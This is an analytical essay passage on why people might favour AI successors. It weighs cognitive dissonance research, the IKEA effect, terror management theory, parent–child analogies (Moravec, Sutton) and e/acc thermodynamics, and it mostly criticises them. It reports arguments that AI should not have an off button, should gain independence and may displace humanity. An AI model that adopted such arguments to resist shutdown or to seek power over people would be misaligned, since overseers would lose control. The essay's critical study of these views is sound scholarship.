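Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, gives the most developed version of the relief explanation. Kulveit treats ideas as memes, pieces of culture that people copy, alter and pass on. Most new combinations of ideas don't spread, but one that eases a widespread discomfort may, whether or not it is true. He focuses on the discomfort of cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding thoughts that don't fit together, and finds five sources of it in current AI development.

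1. *The builder's dilemma.* Most people who advance AI know the argument that humans would probably not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They speed up the work anyway, and they want to see themselves as good.
2. *The sadness of obsolescence.* Better machines threaten to make human achievement and agency matter less, and people grieve for this in advance.
3. *Existential risk.* A future without anything of value is dreadful to think about, so people are drawn to views on which it won't happen or wouldn't be so bad.
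4. *The wrong side of history.* People want to be on the winning side and feel pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable.
5. *The progress heuristic.* Technology has generally improved life over the last few centuries, and warnings about AI clash with the habit of expecting more of the same.

To relieve all this, a story has to let people believe that working on AI makes them heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism supports all three beliefs. Kulveit thinks people can assemble it from ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the extension of moral concern from animals to machines, and a worship of strength that he compares to Italian Futurism. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may also spread parts of it. He expects the pressure to be greatest for people socially close to the development of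 artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and to grow as AGI gets closer.

Kulveit calls this tension a conflict between the brain's models of the world. A commenter replied that the conflict often seems to be between a prediction and a desire, since people want to be the hero. If so, the explanation is ordinary wishful thinking, which doesn't need a special theory of the brain.

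Kulveit's theory is mainly about why successionism spreads, which isn't always why a particular person believes it. An idea can spread because people who feel guilty like repeating it, and then persuade a listener who feels no guilt. The theory doesn't explain that listener's belief, so a critic can't use it to debunk that belief.

At the start of the post, Kulveit says he won't examine whether successionist claims are true. Later he calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and adds an appendix of arguments against them. He can explain why these ideologies spread and also reject them without contradiction, as a historian can with a religion. But his opinion of the arguments also affects his explanation. When a commenter suggested that many people reach successionism by reasoning about value and consciousness, Kulveit replied that he doubted such reasoning played a large part.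 He wrote that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything in these fields, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes.

So Kulveit looks for a psychological explanation partly because he has already judged the arguments to be bad. Someone who thinks they are good will see less need for such an explanation, and can't be expected to treat it as new evidence against them. The rarity of successionist philosophers is evidence that depends less on Kulveit's own judgment, though it concerns only the forms of the view he has in mind. Richard Ngo, another commenter, thought Kulveit should have answered his opponents' arguments before offering a psychological explanation of their views.

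Kulveit's practical advice is milder than his theory. He suggests that people who feel drawn to an elegant solution that makes them the hero should pause and reflect. Successionists can follow this advice without conceding that they are wrong.

### The experiments behind dissonance theory

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. To test it, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave 71 male Stanford students deliberately dull work. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter offered some of them either one dollar or twenty dollars to tell the next participant, who secretly worked for him, that the tasks had been enjoyable. An interviewer who did not know which group each student was in then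 asked for the student's real opinion of the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5.

Students in a control group, who told nobody that the work was fun, rated it −0.45 on average. Those paid twenty dollars rated it −0.05, which was not significantly different. Those paid only one dollar rated it +1.35, significantly higher than either of the other groups (p = 0.02 and p = 0.03). In recordings of the conversations, the one-dollar students did not argue more convincingly than the twenty-dollar students, so extra effort at persuasion didn't explain the result.

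Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that the amount of dissonance depends on the ratio D / (D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that clash with what the person has done and C for the thoughts that justify it. To illustrate, suppose D is 6, and C is 2 for a student paid one dollar to lie but 18 for a student paid twenty. The ratio is then 0.75 for the first student and 0.25 for the second. On this reasoning, a student with a poor excuse for lying would feel more pressure to decide that he had told the truth.

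By this reasoning, a large salary should work on AI builders like the twenty dollars. Among builders who are equally afraid of the outcome, the best-paid should feel the least need to believe that succession is good, which counts against suspecting the richest builders most. The exception would be if taking so much money for dangerous work made them feel worse about themselves.

The experiment was also small. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 students, seven of them from the one-dollar group, which left 20 in each group. Two of those seven had told the next participant that the work was really boring. Excluding such people can exaggerate an effect, because those who refuse to go along may also be the least likely to change their minds.

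Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much money they received. Someone who freely argues against his own opinion can't blame an instruction, so he should feel more dissonance and change his opinion more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. They adapted a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. A comparison group suggested other topics for a university committee to study. The table gives the averages on scales from 1 to 9, where a higher attitude score means more support for the unpopular policy.

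| Essay task | Felt free to refuse | Attitude afterwards | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| On other topics, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but made no significant difference to their attitudes, so the central prediction failed. Arguing for the policy did have a small effect. Students who did so freely ended up more favourable than the comparison group by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. They also reported more discomfort, but the most uncomfortable tended to support the policy less, the opposite of what one would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. The students may instead have persuaded themselves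 by thinking up reasons for the policy.

Critics objected that even the students who wrote on instruction had felt moderately free, so they might have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that ratings of freedom in that condition were even higher in nine earlier studies, which researchers still took as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues accept that their replication does not disprove dissonance theory. It tested only one method and did not repeat the 1959 payment experiment. But the older evidence for that method comes mostly from small groups, and none of the earlier studies they list was preregistered.

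Writing a five-minute essay about fees is also very different from spending ten years on AI. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* discusses research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, which demand more of people. For now, the large replication supports only the modest claim that builders who regularly argue for AI successors may partly persuade themselves, whether or not they feel guilty. The students who argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them afterwards, so an effect of that size would not turn someone who dreads human extinction into someone who wants it.

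### Guilty builders and innocent successionists

Most builders do not appear to be successionists, although many of them must want recognition and know the arguments about risk. Kulveit himself lists other ways for them to relieve the tension. They can say that it is better if the good guys develop AGI, that people who care about safety need to be close to the work, or that the risk isn't very high. In Festinger and Carlsmith's terms, the story about the good guys adds to C, since it gives builders a better excuse for what they do. Successionism reduces D by making the outcome they fear acceptable. The excuse is surely easier to adopt, because it doesn't require anyone to stop caring whether humanity survives.

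Kulveit calls successionism a less common but unsurprising result of the pressure. The theory would also fit a world where every builder believed in the good guys, so it doesn't explain much about why some become successionists. It would explain more if it specified which builders can't believe the easier stories. These would be people who think extinction is likely and don't trust their own company to prevent it, but who won't leave. The builder from an AI lab whom Teslo met in San Francisco comes close to this description, but even he was resigned to AI rule rather than welcoming it.

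Some successionists don't build AI. One commenter on Kulveit's post, a self-described "Unionist/successionist", wrote that he does not work in AI and so lacks the temptations that Kulveit describes. He argued that if there are many effective ways to destroy civilization, humans will find them before long even without powerful AI. An AI much more capable than humans could probably protect itself. He concluded that the realistic choice is between a future in which at least AI survives, and perhaps protects us too, and one with no intelligence left in the solar system.

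He has no guilt about building AI and no career to glorify, so neither motive can explain his view. But he may still feel other tensions on Kulveit's list. His argument offers some comfort to anyone who dreads extinction, because it implies that something will survive. When another commenter complained that few people face the builder's dilemma, someone replied that the five tensions together probably affect more than a minority of the population. That reply makes the theory harder to test, because if most people feel these tensions and very few become successionists, feeling them does little to predict who will.

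Another commenter thought that Kulveit had wrongly attributed his own feelings to successionists. In the commenter's view, most successionists trust in progress and have never seriously considered the downsides, so they never felt the fear or sadness that Kulveit describes them as escaping. Sutton's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, which Landymore quotes, would fit this. He said that humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now, but that replacing them would be OK if they were really holding the universe back. However, Sutton might sound just as calm if he had once been distressed and then found relief.

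### Do prestige and relief pass the four-part test?

Prestige is a real motive, and Geraci shows that promises of transcendence have brought people attention. But nobody has shown that builders who want more recognition are more likely to favour succession. The evidence that builders favour it to relieve guilt is weaker still, because the best recent experiment found no sign that discomfort made people change their minds. Neither motive alone can explain most successionism, because many guilty or ambitious builders reject the view and some people outside the industry accept it.

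The case that both motives are off-track is stronger. A builder can enjoy his colleagues' admiration today even if his successor turns out to be a disaster. Relief from guilt may be worse than off-track, since the guilt comes from the builder's own earlier judgment that ending humanity would be bad. If such judgments are at all reliable, builders will feel guilty more often if succession really is bad, and so will more often approve of it to relieve their guilt.

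A builder's approval could therefore even count against succession. Suppose a quarter of builders decide by reflection, and approve 80 percent of the time if succession is good and 20 percent if it is bad. The other three quarters decide out of a need for relief, and approve 30 percent of the time if succession is good and 70 percent if it is bad. Overall, 42.5 percent of builders would approve of a good succession and 57.5 percent of a bad one. With these invented rates, approval counts against succession whenever more than 60 percent of builders decide out of a need for relief. Nothing suggests that the real share is close to that high.

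Some successionists clearly offer independent reasons. The commenter's argument about extinction may be wrong. Perhaps humans can prevent other catastrophes, or perhaps a surviving AI would have no experiences and its survival would be worth nothing. These are objections to the argument itself, and they would be just as strong if he worked at an AI company.

### What a survey would have to ask

A useful survey would cover AI builders, researchers who know as much about AI but don't build it, and people in other technical jobs. It would be anonymous, since people may hide an unpopular view. It would also include separate questions about whether AI should rule and whether a future without humans would be acceptable. The pattern of answers should differ depending on whether prestige or relief motivates the wish for AI successors.

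| What the survey measures | If prestige is the cause | If relief is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| How much credit builders expect | Those who expect more credit approve more | Credit makes little difference among equally worried builders |
| How likely builders think it is that their work will end humanity | Makes little difference among builders who expect equal credit | Those who think it likelier, but stay in the job, approve more |
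| Approval of a successor whose makers remain anonymous forever | Lower than for one whose makers become famous | About the same |

If successionism has already relieved someone's distress, he will appear as calm in a survey today as someone who never worried. Researchers would therefore have to question people when they enter the industry and again a few years later. The relief explanation would gain support if the people who were most distressed at the start, and stayed, were the most likely to become successionists. It would lose support if calm newcomers converted just as often, or if most successionists had held the view before they took the job.

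The survey would need to be large. If 5 percent of builders were successionists, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them, and perhaps only a handful would have changed their minds between interviews. Asking how strongly people approve would give more information than a yes-or-no question. Researchers could also follow people who leave for other work, to see whether their approval fades even though they have heard no new arguments. If it stays the same, their jobs were probably not what kept them convinced.

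## Do people want AI successors because they see AI as their children?

Prestige and relief from guilt both benefit the builder himself, whereas parents often hope that their children will outdo them, and are glad when it happens even if the parents get no credit. Someone who felt this way about AI might welcome it taking over the world much as a shopkeeper welcomes his daughter taking over the shop. Vox, in a definition that Torres quotes, uses the language of family to describe successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir".

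### From "mind children" to the off button

Hans Moravec made the comparison famous with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that machines still needed the kind of attention a newborn needs, but that within a century they would become as complex as people, and later far more so. They would work for humans for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Moravec thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. In an article the next year, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he cheerfully announced that the human race was "in its last century". He also saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form", a phrase quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. This is a stronger claim than calling them our children, because parents and children are different people.

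Richard Sutton is more interested in how people should raise AI. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton suggested that people might treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools, though not, for example, self-driving cars. "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled," he later told IBM. He expected people to guide and teach AI, which would then become independent, as children do. In remarks to the Wall Street Journal that Landymore repeats, he also asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

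Sutton explained the comparison further to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said people could regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. He called this a choice, though he found it odd that people could choose something they feel so strongly. He had already argued that succession was inevitable, so he seems to be recommending parental feeling to people who, in his opinion, will have successors anyway. A critic may therefore be wrong to say that Sutton accepts AI successors because he loves them like children. He also told Patel that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", a reason unrelated to parenthood.

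Other people may really feel like an AI's parent because they made it, because they hope it will outlive them, or because it talks to them as a person would. Psychologists have studied all three tendencies, but rarely in connection with AI successors.

### What people pay for their own handiwork

In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely measured how much people overvalue things they have made. They asked half of 52 students to assemble a plain IKEA storage box and showed the rest an identical box, already assembled. Each student then bid real money for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and students who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so it made sense to bid exactly what the box was worth to them. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents, a premium of 63 percent.

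In another experiment, people folded paper cranes and frogs. They bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid only 5 cents for it. Other people bid 27 cents for origami by experts, so the amateurs valued their own work nearly as highly as others valued the experts' work. Finishing also mattered. Builders who completed their box bid $1.46 for it, while those the researchers stopped two steps before the end bid 59 cents.

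Later studies support the effect but complicate the explanation. Marko Sarstedt, Doreen Neubert and Kati Barth (2017) found it again when they tested the same idea with different materials. Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood (2018) found it in five- and six-year-olds but not in younger children. Extra effort did not strengthen the effect in these children, and ownership alone did not explain it. Marsh and her colleagues suggest that people value their creations as part of how they see themselves.

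This cause is clearly off-track, because people overvalued frogs they had made badly. An engineer may well overrate his AI in the same way. But valuing a storage box thirty cents more is a much smaller step than agreeing to be replaced. The bias also favours one's own creation over other people's, just as parents leave their house to their own children rather than to a cleverer child on the same street. An engineer who has it should want his own laboratory's model to inherit the world and care much less about a rival's. Daniel Faggella, by contrast, asks for a worthy successor no matter who builds it.

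Sutton comes closer to the pattern. He helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he expects people to look back on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a "momentary fixation". He could be partial to his own approach or right about the technology, but either way he does not have a parent's fondness for the AI systems that most people now use.

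### Living on through machines

Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through one's children, work or community. Moravec and Kurzweil promised a more literal immortality through mind uploading, which Thelot (2026) calls a techno-utopian dream in *The AI Apocalypse*. People who expect AI to replace them can hope only for the symbolic kind. One researcher at Faggella's symposium, for example, thought the human spirit would live on in systems that had learned from human writing.

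According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, people cope with the fear of death by investing in things that will outlast them. Researchers usually test this by asking some participants to write about their own death and others about something else, such as dental pain. When Arnaud Wisman and Jamie Goldenberg (2005) ran this test in the Netherlands, men who had written about death said they wanted more children than the other men did. Women showed no such effect unless the researchers had first suggested that motherhood was compatible with a career. Immo Fritsche and colleagues (2007) found the effect in both sexes in Germany. The evidence about creative work is thinner. Rotem Perach and Wisman found that after a reminder of death, people with more creative achievements had fewer thoughts of death, but only if creative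 goals mattered to them.

These results depend on a method that has since done badly in a large replication. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic experiment in which Americans who thought about death became more hostile to a critic of their country. They found no effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. Defenders of the theory replied that the analysis included laboratories with too few participants, and reported an effect in larger samples from laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice. Nobody seems to have repeated the studies about children on a comparable scale, and those studies deserve little confidence until somebody does.

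Many people clearly want to leave something behind, but this wish does not explain why anyone would choose AI successors, since it could equally lead them to favor their biological descendants. AI successors are also an uncertain way to satisfy it. A novelist who hopes to live on through her books needs readers who understand them, and she can't know whether an AI civilization would contain any.

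### Hearing a person in the machine

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. ELIZA mostly turned users' statements into questions, and today's chatbots are far more convincing. In a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), 67 percent thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Frequent users were more likely to think so, but the survey couldn't show whether using ChatGPT had persuaded them.

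A sentence such as "I'm frightened" is good evidence of a feeling when a person says it, but much weaker evidence when a language model produces it. The model learned from people who wrote such sentences, so it could produce them whether or not it felt anything. An impression that an AI has feelings is therefore largely unreliable if it rests only on fluent speech. Some future AI may have experiences, but people would need other evidence to know.

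This explanation is a poor fit for the best-known people who compare AIs to children. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* when no machine could hold a real conversation. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that language skill makes up only 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. The explanation may work better for someone who has confided in a chatbot for years and would rather leave the future to it than to their relatives. Still, if so many people can imagine a conscious ChatGPT and so few want it to replace them, most must need some further reason to become successionists.

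### A child, or PepsiCo?

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that many people feel they should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever those descendants decide to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AI to the children we raise, and that it would be "just as accurate" to compare it to the corporations we create. Optimists imagine machine children spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. Christiano found it as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its own strange kind of profit. He thought this might be valuable too, but that it was far from obvious.

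Christiano considered it crude to compare AIs to either children or corporations. But someone who feels warmly towards AI successors when he pictures children, and stops when he pictures PepsiCo, is responding to the comparison rather than to anything he has learned about AI. To find out which comparison is closer, we have to look at the features that make parents willing to let their children go.

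Parents know roughly what they are getting because a child has a human body and human emotions. They can tell what hurts her and what sort of adult she might become. An AI may learn everything people have written about grief without being able to grieve. Sutton offers the designer's understanding as a substitute for this shared nature. He told Patel that parents produce intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, while designers understand what they make and can change it. Such understanding would be reassuring, but developers currently train large neural networks rather than design them in detail, and often can't explain what the networks do. Patel objected that people would be giving great power to entities they don't fully understand.

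Sutton puts most of his trust in upbringing. He told IBM that children adopt compassion and fairness when adults show these qualities, that AI could learn in the same way, and that people who treat AI as an enemy risk building systems that resist them. NUS News reported that he made a similar point in Singapore, saying that people who grow up where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate. But children learn from a good example partly because they are born ready to imitate their parents and to want their affection. A crocodile isn't born with these traits, so growing up in the same loving home wouldn't teach it compassion or fairness.

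Whether an AI has anything like a child's readiness to learn values depends on what its developers build and reward. In a July 2026 lecture reported by the Chinese site ScienceNet, Sutton said that an agent should discover regularities for itself, like a baby, from its actions, observations and rewards, rather than have researchers build in the ones humans have found. He was talking about knowledge of the world and may think differently about values. But babies start with a great deal that such an agent would lack, and companies will probably choose many of its rewards with customers in mind, which makes training it more like developing a commercial product.

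Patel thought that people should at least give AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, just as parents teach their children values without planning their whole careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton broadly accepted this, and said that children will always develop values that their parents and grandparents find strange. Human societies can usually live with that, because millions of families bring up their children differently and make different mistakes. If a company makes a mistake in training one AI and then runs a million copies of it, every copy has the same flaw.

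The off button is Sutton's most persuasive image, since most parents would be appalled by one for their own children. But societies do stop grown children who do wrong, by arresting and imprisoning them, and even their parents may agree that this was necessary. This works because adults are about equally strong, but nobody could count on arresting a superintelligence. Switching off an AI might also be nothing like killing a child, just as dissolving a corporation isn't considered murder. That depends on whether the AI has experiences and whether it can be switched on again unharmed.

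Parents also give up control gradually, over about twenty years, as the child shows what she can handle. Someone who took the comparison seriously would want AI to gain independence in small steps that people could reverse, and would object to companies racing to get there first.

The comparison between AIs and children is weakest on who the parents are. A few companies build the most capable AIs, so most of the billions of people who will have to live with them are not their parents. Sutton told Patel that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or nation states either. That is true, but people generally regard it as a fault, so it doesn't justify doing the same with AI. He also said that change should be voluntary. That condition is very hard to meet because, as *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out, most humans want their own children to inherit the future.

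### Does a maker have a parent's reasons?

Even if the comparison is poor, parental feeling might not be something one can debunk. Ordinary parental love has a biological cause too, since natural selection favoured parents who cared for their young, however little the young deserved it. Yet hardly anyone concludes that loving one's children is a mistake. The doting mother in Kahane's example can't treat her admiration for her son as evidence that he has behaved well, but there is nothing wrong with her love for him.

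In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that a father's reason for loving his daughter is the relationship itself, the fact that she is his daughter. If he loved her only for her wit and kindness, he ought to be willing to exchange her for a wittier and kinder girl. If he loved her for no reason at all, it would be hard to say why his devotion is appropriate when the same devotion from a stranger would be peculiar. So his love only has to track the fact that she is his child, not her merits, and parental love tracks that quite well.

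On this view, the biological cause of parental love is not off-track in the way that matters. A sceptic may answer that evolution also made us believe family relationships give us reasons. But that challenge, like Street's, threatens so much of what people value that few critics of successionism will want to rely on it.

A builder who loves his AI can favor it as a successor because it is his, without claiming that it is better than humanity. But making something does not by itself make someone a parent. Parenthood requires at least a child whose life can go well or badly, and it usually involves years of care. If AIs have no experiences, the builder may still love his AI deeply, as a man may love a boat he built, but his love gives nobody a reason to hand the future to it.

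If AIs have experiences, their makers have created vulnerable beings and plausibly owe them something, as even an absent father owes something to his child. It is less clear that each maker has a parent's special bond with them. An engineer who spent six months cleaning training data has less shared history with the finished model than some of its users have. It is also unclear whether he would be the parent of the model, of every one of its copies, or of a character that exists for the length of a conversation.

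A parent's reasons are also personal. A father's love for his daughter gives him, but not his neighbor, a reason to pay for her education. Successionists, however, think that all of humanity should accept AI successors. They could say that AI is the child of all humanity because it learned from human writing. But people who wrote a few forum posts that ended up in a training set did not decide to have a child, and they may already have children of their own.

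The appeal to kinship also conflicts with Page's charge of speciesism against Musk. If it is wrong to favour humans because they are ours, it is also wrong to favour AIs for that reason. Sutton invited Patel to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe", but from that point of view nobody's children are special.

### From loving a child to putting it in charge

Suppose an AI is conscious and its makers really are like parents to it. They would have reason to protect it, oppose its deletion and perhaps campaign for its legal rights, but they would still have no reason to give it power over other people. A mayor may pay her son's debts out of love, but she may not make him chief of police for that reason. The people he would police could fairly object, and her love for him would not justify the appointment to them.

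Patel pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and that people would not feel comfortable handing power to a next generation of Nazis merely because the Nazis were their descendants. Christiano similarly distinguished whether an AI deserves moral sympathy from whether it would make a good successor. An AI could suffer, and so deserve sympathy, but have aims that would make it a terrible ruler. He also worried that people would feel too much sympathy for AIs, because companies will be able to make ones that are especially good at arousing it.

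Sutton's suggestion that some AIs might be citizens supports a much weaker conclusion than succession. Citizens have rights and perhaps a vote, but they obey laws that other people helped to make, and they can lose elections. Someone could accept everything Sutton says about respecting AI and conclude that a conscious AI should have only one vote.

Older generations give up power because they grow frail and die, and they leave the world to everyone's children together. No family expects its own child to replace all the others. These differences from AI succession weaken a reply successionists may make, that every generation takes over from its parents and nobody asks the young to prove they are fit to rule.

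Sutton has spoken in favour of something like each kind of inheritance. According to Truthdig, he has said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. But when an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he said he didn't think that was true at all, and that the world would become more exciting and interesting for them. A loving parent could want an AI child to grow up in a world that is better for humans too, and still do everything possible to prevent AIs from displacing us.

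## Do people want AI successors because they believe in technological progress?

Someone who feels nothing like a parent's love for AI may still welcome AI successors as the next step in a long history of improvement. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* counts the habit of expecting good things from technology among the pressures behind the view. But "belief in progress" can mean at least four different beliefs:

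- Technology has usually made life better.
- Evolution or physics has a direction, and we should help it along.
- Humanity exists to bring forth something greater than itself.
- Moral progress means caring about more kinds of beings.

People can hold any of these without the others, and some of them give no support to AI succession at all.

### Optimists who keep humans in charge

The best-known recent defence of technology is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He matches old problems with the inventions that solved them, such as darkness with electric light and pandemics with vaccines, and thinks more technology can solve any material problem. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it down will cause deaths, which he considers a form of murder.

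Yet Andreessen does not want successors. He writes that "all the machines work for us" and that humans will always be the masters of technology. He hopes for more people, perhaps 50 billion on Earth and others on new planets, and lists depopulation among his enemies. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks people are meant to be useful and proud. By these standards, an AI civilization with no need for humans would be a disaster. Other enthusiasts also expect to be part of the future. Fortune (2023) reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told investors that humanity plus AI would produce a new kind of "superhuman".

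Andreessen names the British philosopher Nick Land as a patron saint of his movement and borrows from him the phrase "techno-capital machine", which describes how markets and technology drive each other. But Land expects a very different outcome from this process. The philosopher Vincent Lê, quoted in Science and Culture Today, writes that Land finds joy in the idea that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". On Lê's reading, humans can contribute to this future only by getting out of the way.

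Andreessen and Land both believe in accelerating technology but disagree about whom it is for. To explain Land's view, a critic needs a further cause that doesn't apply to Andreessen. Optimism about technology might still be a partial cause, since it could lead people to read writers like Land, or make warnings about AI sound to them like old complaints about railways.

### How far the record of progress reaches

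The belief that technology helps people is generally reasonable. Most people trust vaccines because vaccines have worked, and they would trust inventions less if inventions had usually made them poorer or sicker. There is also evidence that societies can be too cautious. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. A reader objected that this leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never win approval. The estimate may therefore understate the benefits of regulation, but delaying good drugs still harms people, and that harm is easy to overlook.

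This record comes from cases in which humans remained the beneficiaries. Andreessen's own account of markets helps explain why. A sale goes through only if both buyer and seller expect to gain, so inventors get rich by making things people want. If AIs ran the economy for themselves, humans might have nothing to sell and no money to spend, and inventors would then no longer need to please them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that AI could destroy humanity, recalls his father saying that modern regulators would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. The joke works because cars were so useful to people, and even a saddle maker could learn another trade and buy one. Horses couldn't adapt this way, and people bred far fewer of them once they weren't needed for transport. AI succession could put humans in the horses' position.

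The size of the possible loss is also new. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a badly made steam engine in 1800 might have killed dozens of people, so history is a poor guide to technologies with far more destructive power. At the top of the range in the drug figures, faster approval would save 115,000 people a year, after subtracting the 5,000 whom the delay protects. Eight billion deaths would cancel out about 70,000 years of that saving. No civilization can look back on a technology that destroyed it, so the absence of such a case from our history is less reassuring than it seems.

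A successionist can reply that he never promised humans would benefit, and that the successors' lives will be good enough to make up for the loss. But the history of vaccines and electric light can't support this claim, because it doesn't show whether machines can have good lives.

### The "will of the universe"

In May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, someone using the name "Beff Jezos" announced on Twitter a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to base the movement on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

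Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can rearrange itself to absorb energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy has become. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better. Jezos and bayeslord treat capitalism as a still larger form of intelligence that finds resources and uses them for growth. They want people to follow this "will of the universe" by speeding up the process. They say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life because intelligence must leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

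The physics is weaker than this suggests. Jezos and bayeslord rely on results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which in simplified form include the formula

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy that a process produces and k is a constant of nature. If ΔS is 10k, the process is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the same process in reverse. The formula helps explain why hot coffee cools and doesn't draw its heat back out of the room. It only compares a process with its reverse, so it can't show by itself whether the matter on Earth will end up as forests or data centres.

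Even if physics did favour data centres, it wouldn't follow that anyone should want them. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives her no reason to die. A description of what tends to happen can't show what ought to happen without a judgment about what is good.

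That objection doesn't depend on why anyone believes the argument. Verdon may have come to it through his training in physics, a love of grand theories or long reflection, but the argument would still be missing a step. A critic who can point out the missing step gains little from speculating about his motives.

Jezos and bayeslord do make the missing judgment in their notes, but they don't argue for it. They first describe matter turning free energy into entropy. When they describe their aims, though, they say civilization turns free energy into "utility", a word for what someone finds useful or good. They presumably care about something other than entropy, since burning a library produces it much faster than reading the books does.

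Jezos seems to care about consciousness. A defender in the discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. The notes offer reassurance that "zombie" intelligences, which have no experiences, would lose out in evolution to conscious ones, but this is a guess. Chess programs beat every human player, apparently without experiencing anything, and the same might be true of a program that ran a company. If evolution favoured zombies, Jezos would have to choose between consciousness and the will of the universe. If he chose consciousness, he would be admitting that the direction of the universe was never what made AI successors good.

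Jezos and bayeslord also argue that humans would not exist if every earlier species had feared evolutionary forks. We can be glad that our ancestors evolved into us, but that would not have given *Homo erectus* a reason to step aside.

### Did humanity evolve to build AI?

Ginevra Lily Davis finds a purpose for humanity in evolution rather than physics. In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, she observes that a finch's curved beak has a purpose, cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. Humans might have a purpose in the same sense. Computer chips need billions of precisely arranged parts, so they can't form by chance in a warm pool, the way the first carbon-based life may have. Digital intelligence could therefore arise on Earth only after evolution produced a living thing clever enough to build it.

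Davis knows that a purpose alone doesn't give life meaning. She cites Robert Nozick's example of people who discover that aliens bred them for food. They would learn why they exist, but few would embrace being eaten as the meaning of life. Davis thinks people want a purpose that is cosmic in scale, personally relevant and morally good. Superintelligence would be cosmic if it spread through the universe, and personal because developers train AI on human writing, including ordinary people's posts. She admits the moral condition is the hardest to meet.

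The comparison with the finch fails. Finches have curved beaks because earlier finches with such beaks got more food and left more offspring, but none of our ancestors left more offspring by building a superintelligence. Their brains helped them find food, raise children and get along with one another, and only much later did people use such brains to design computer chips. Being able to design chips doesn't mean humans evolved for that purpose, any more than being able to compose operas means we evolved to compose them.

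The remaining condition is moral. Davis argues that building a superintelligence seems safe whether or not anything is really good. If some things are, silicon minds should be able to discover them as well as biological ones can. If nothing is, we lose nothing of value even if a superintelligence destroys everything we care about.

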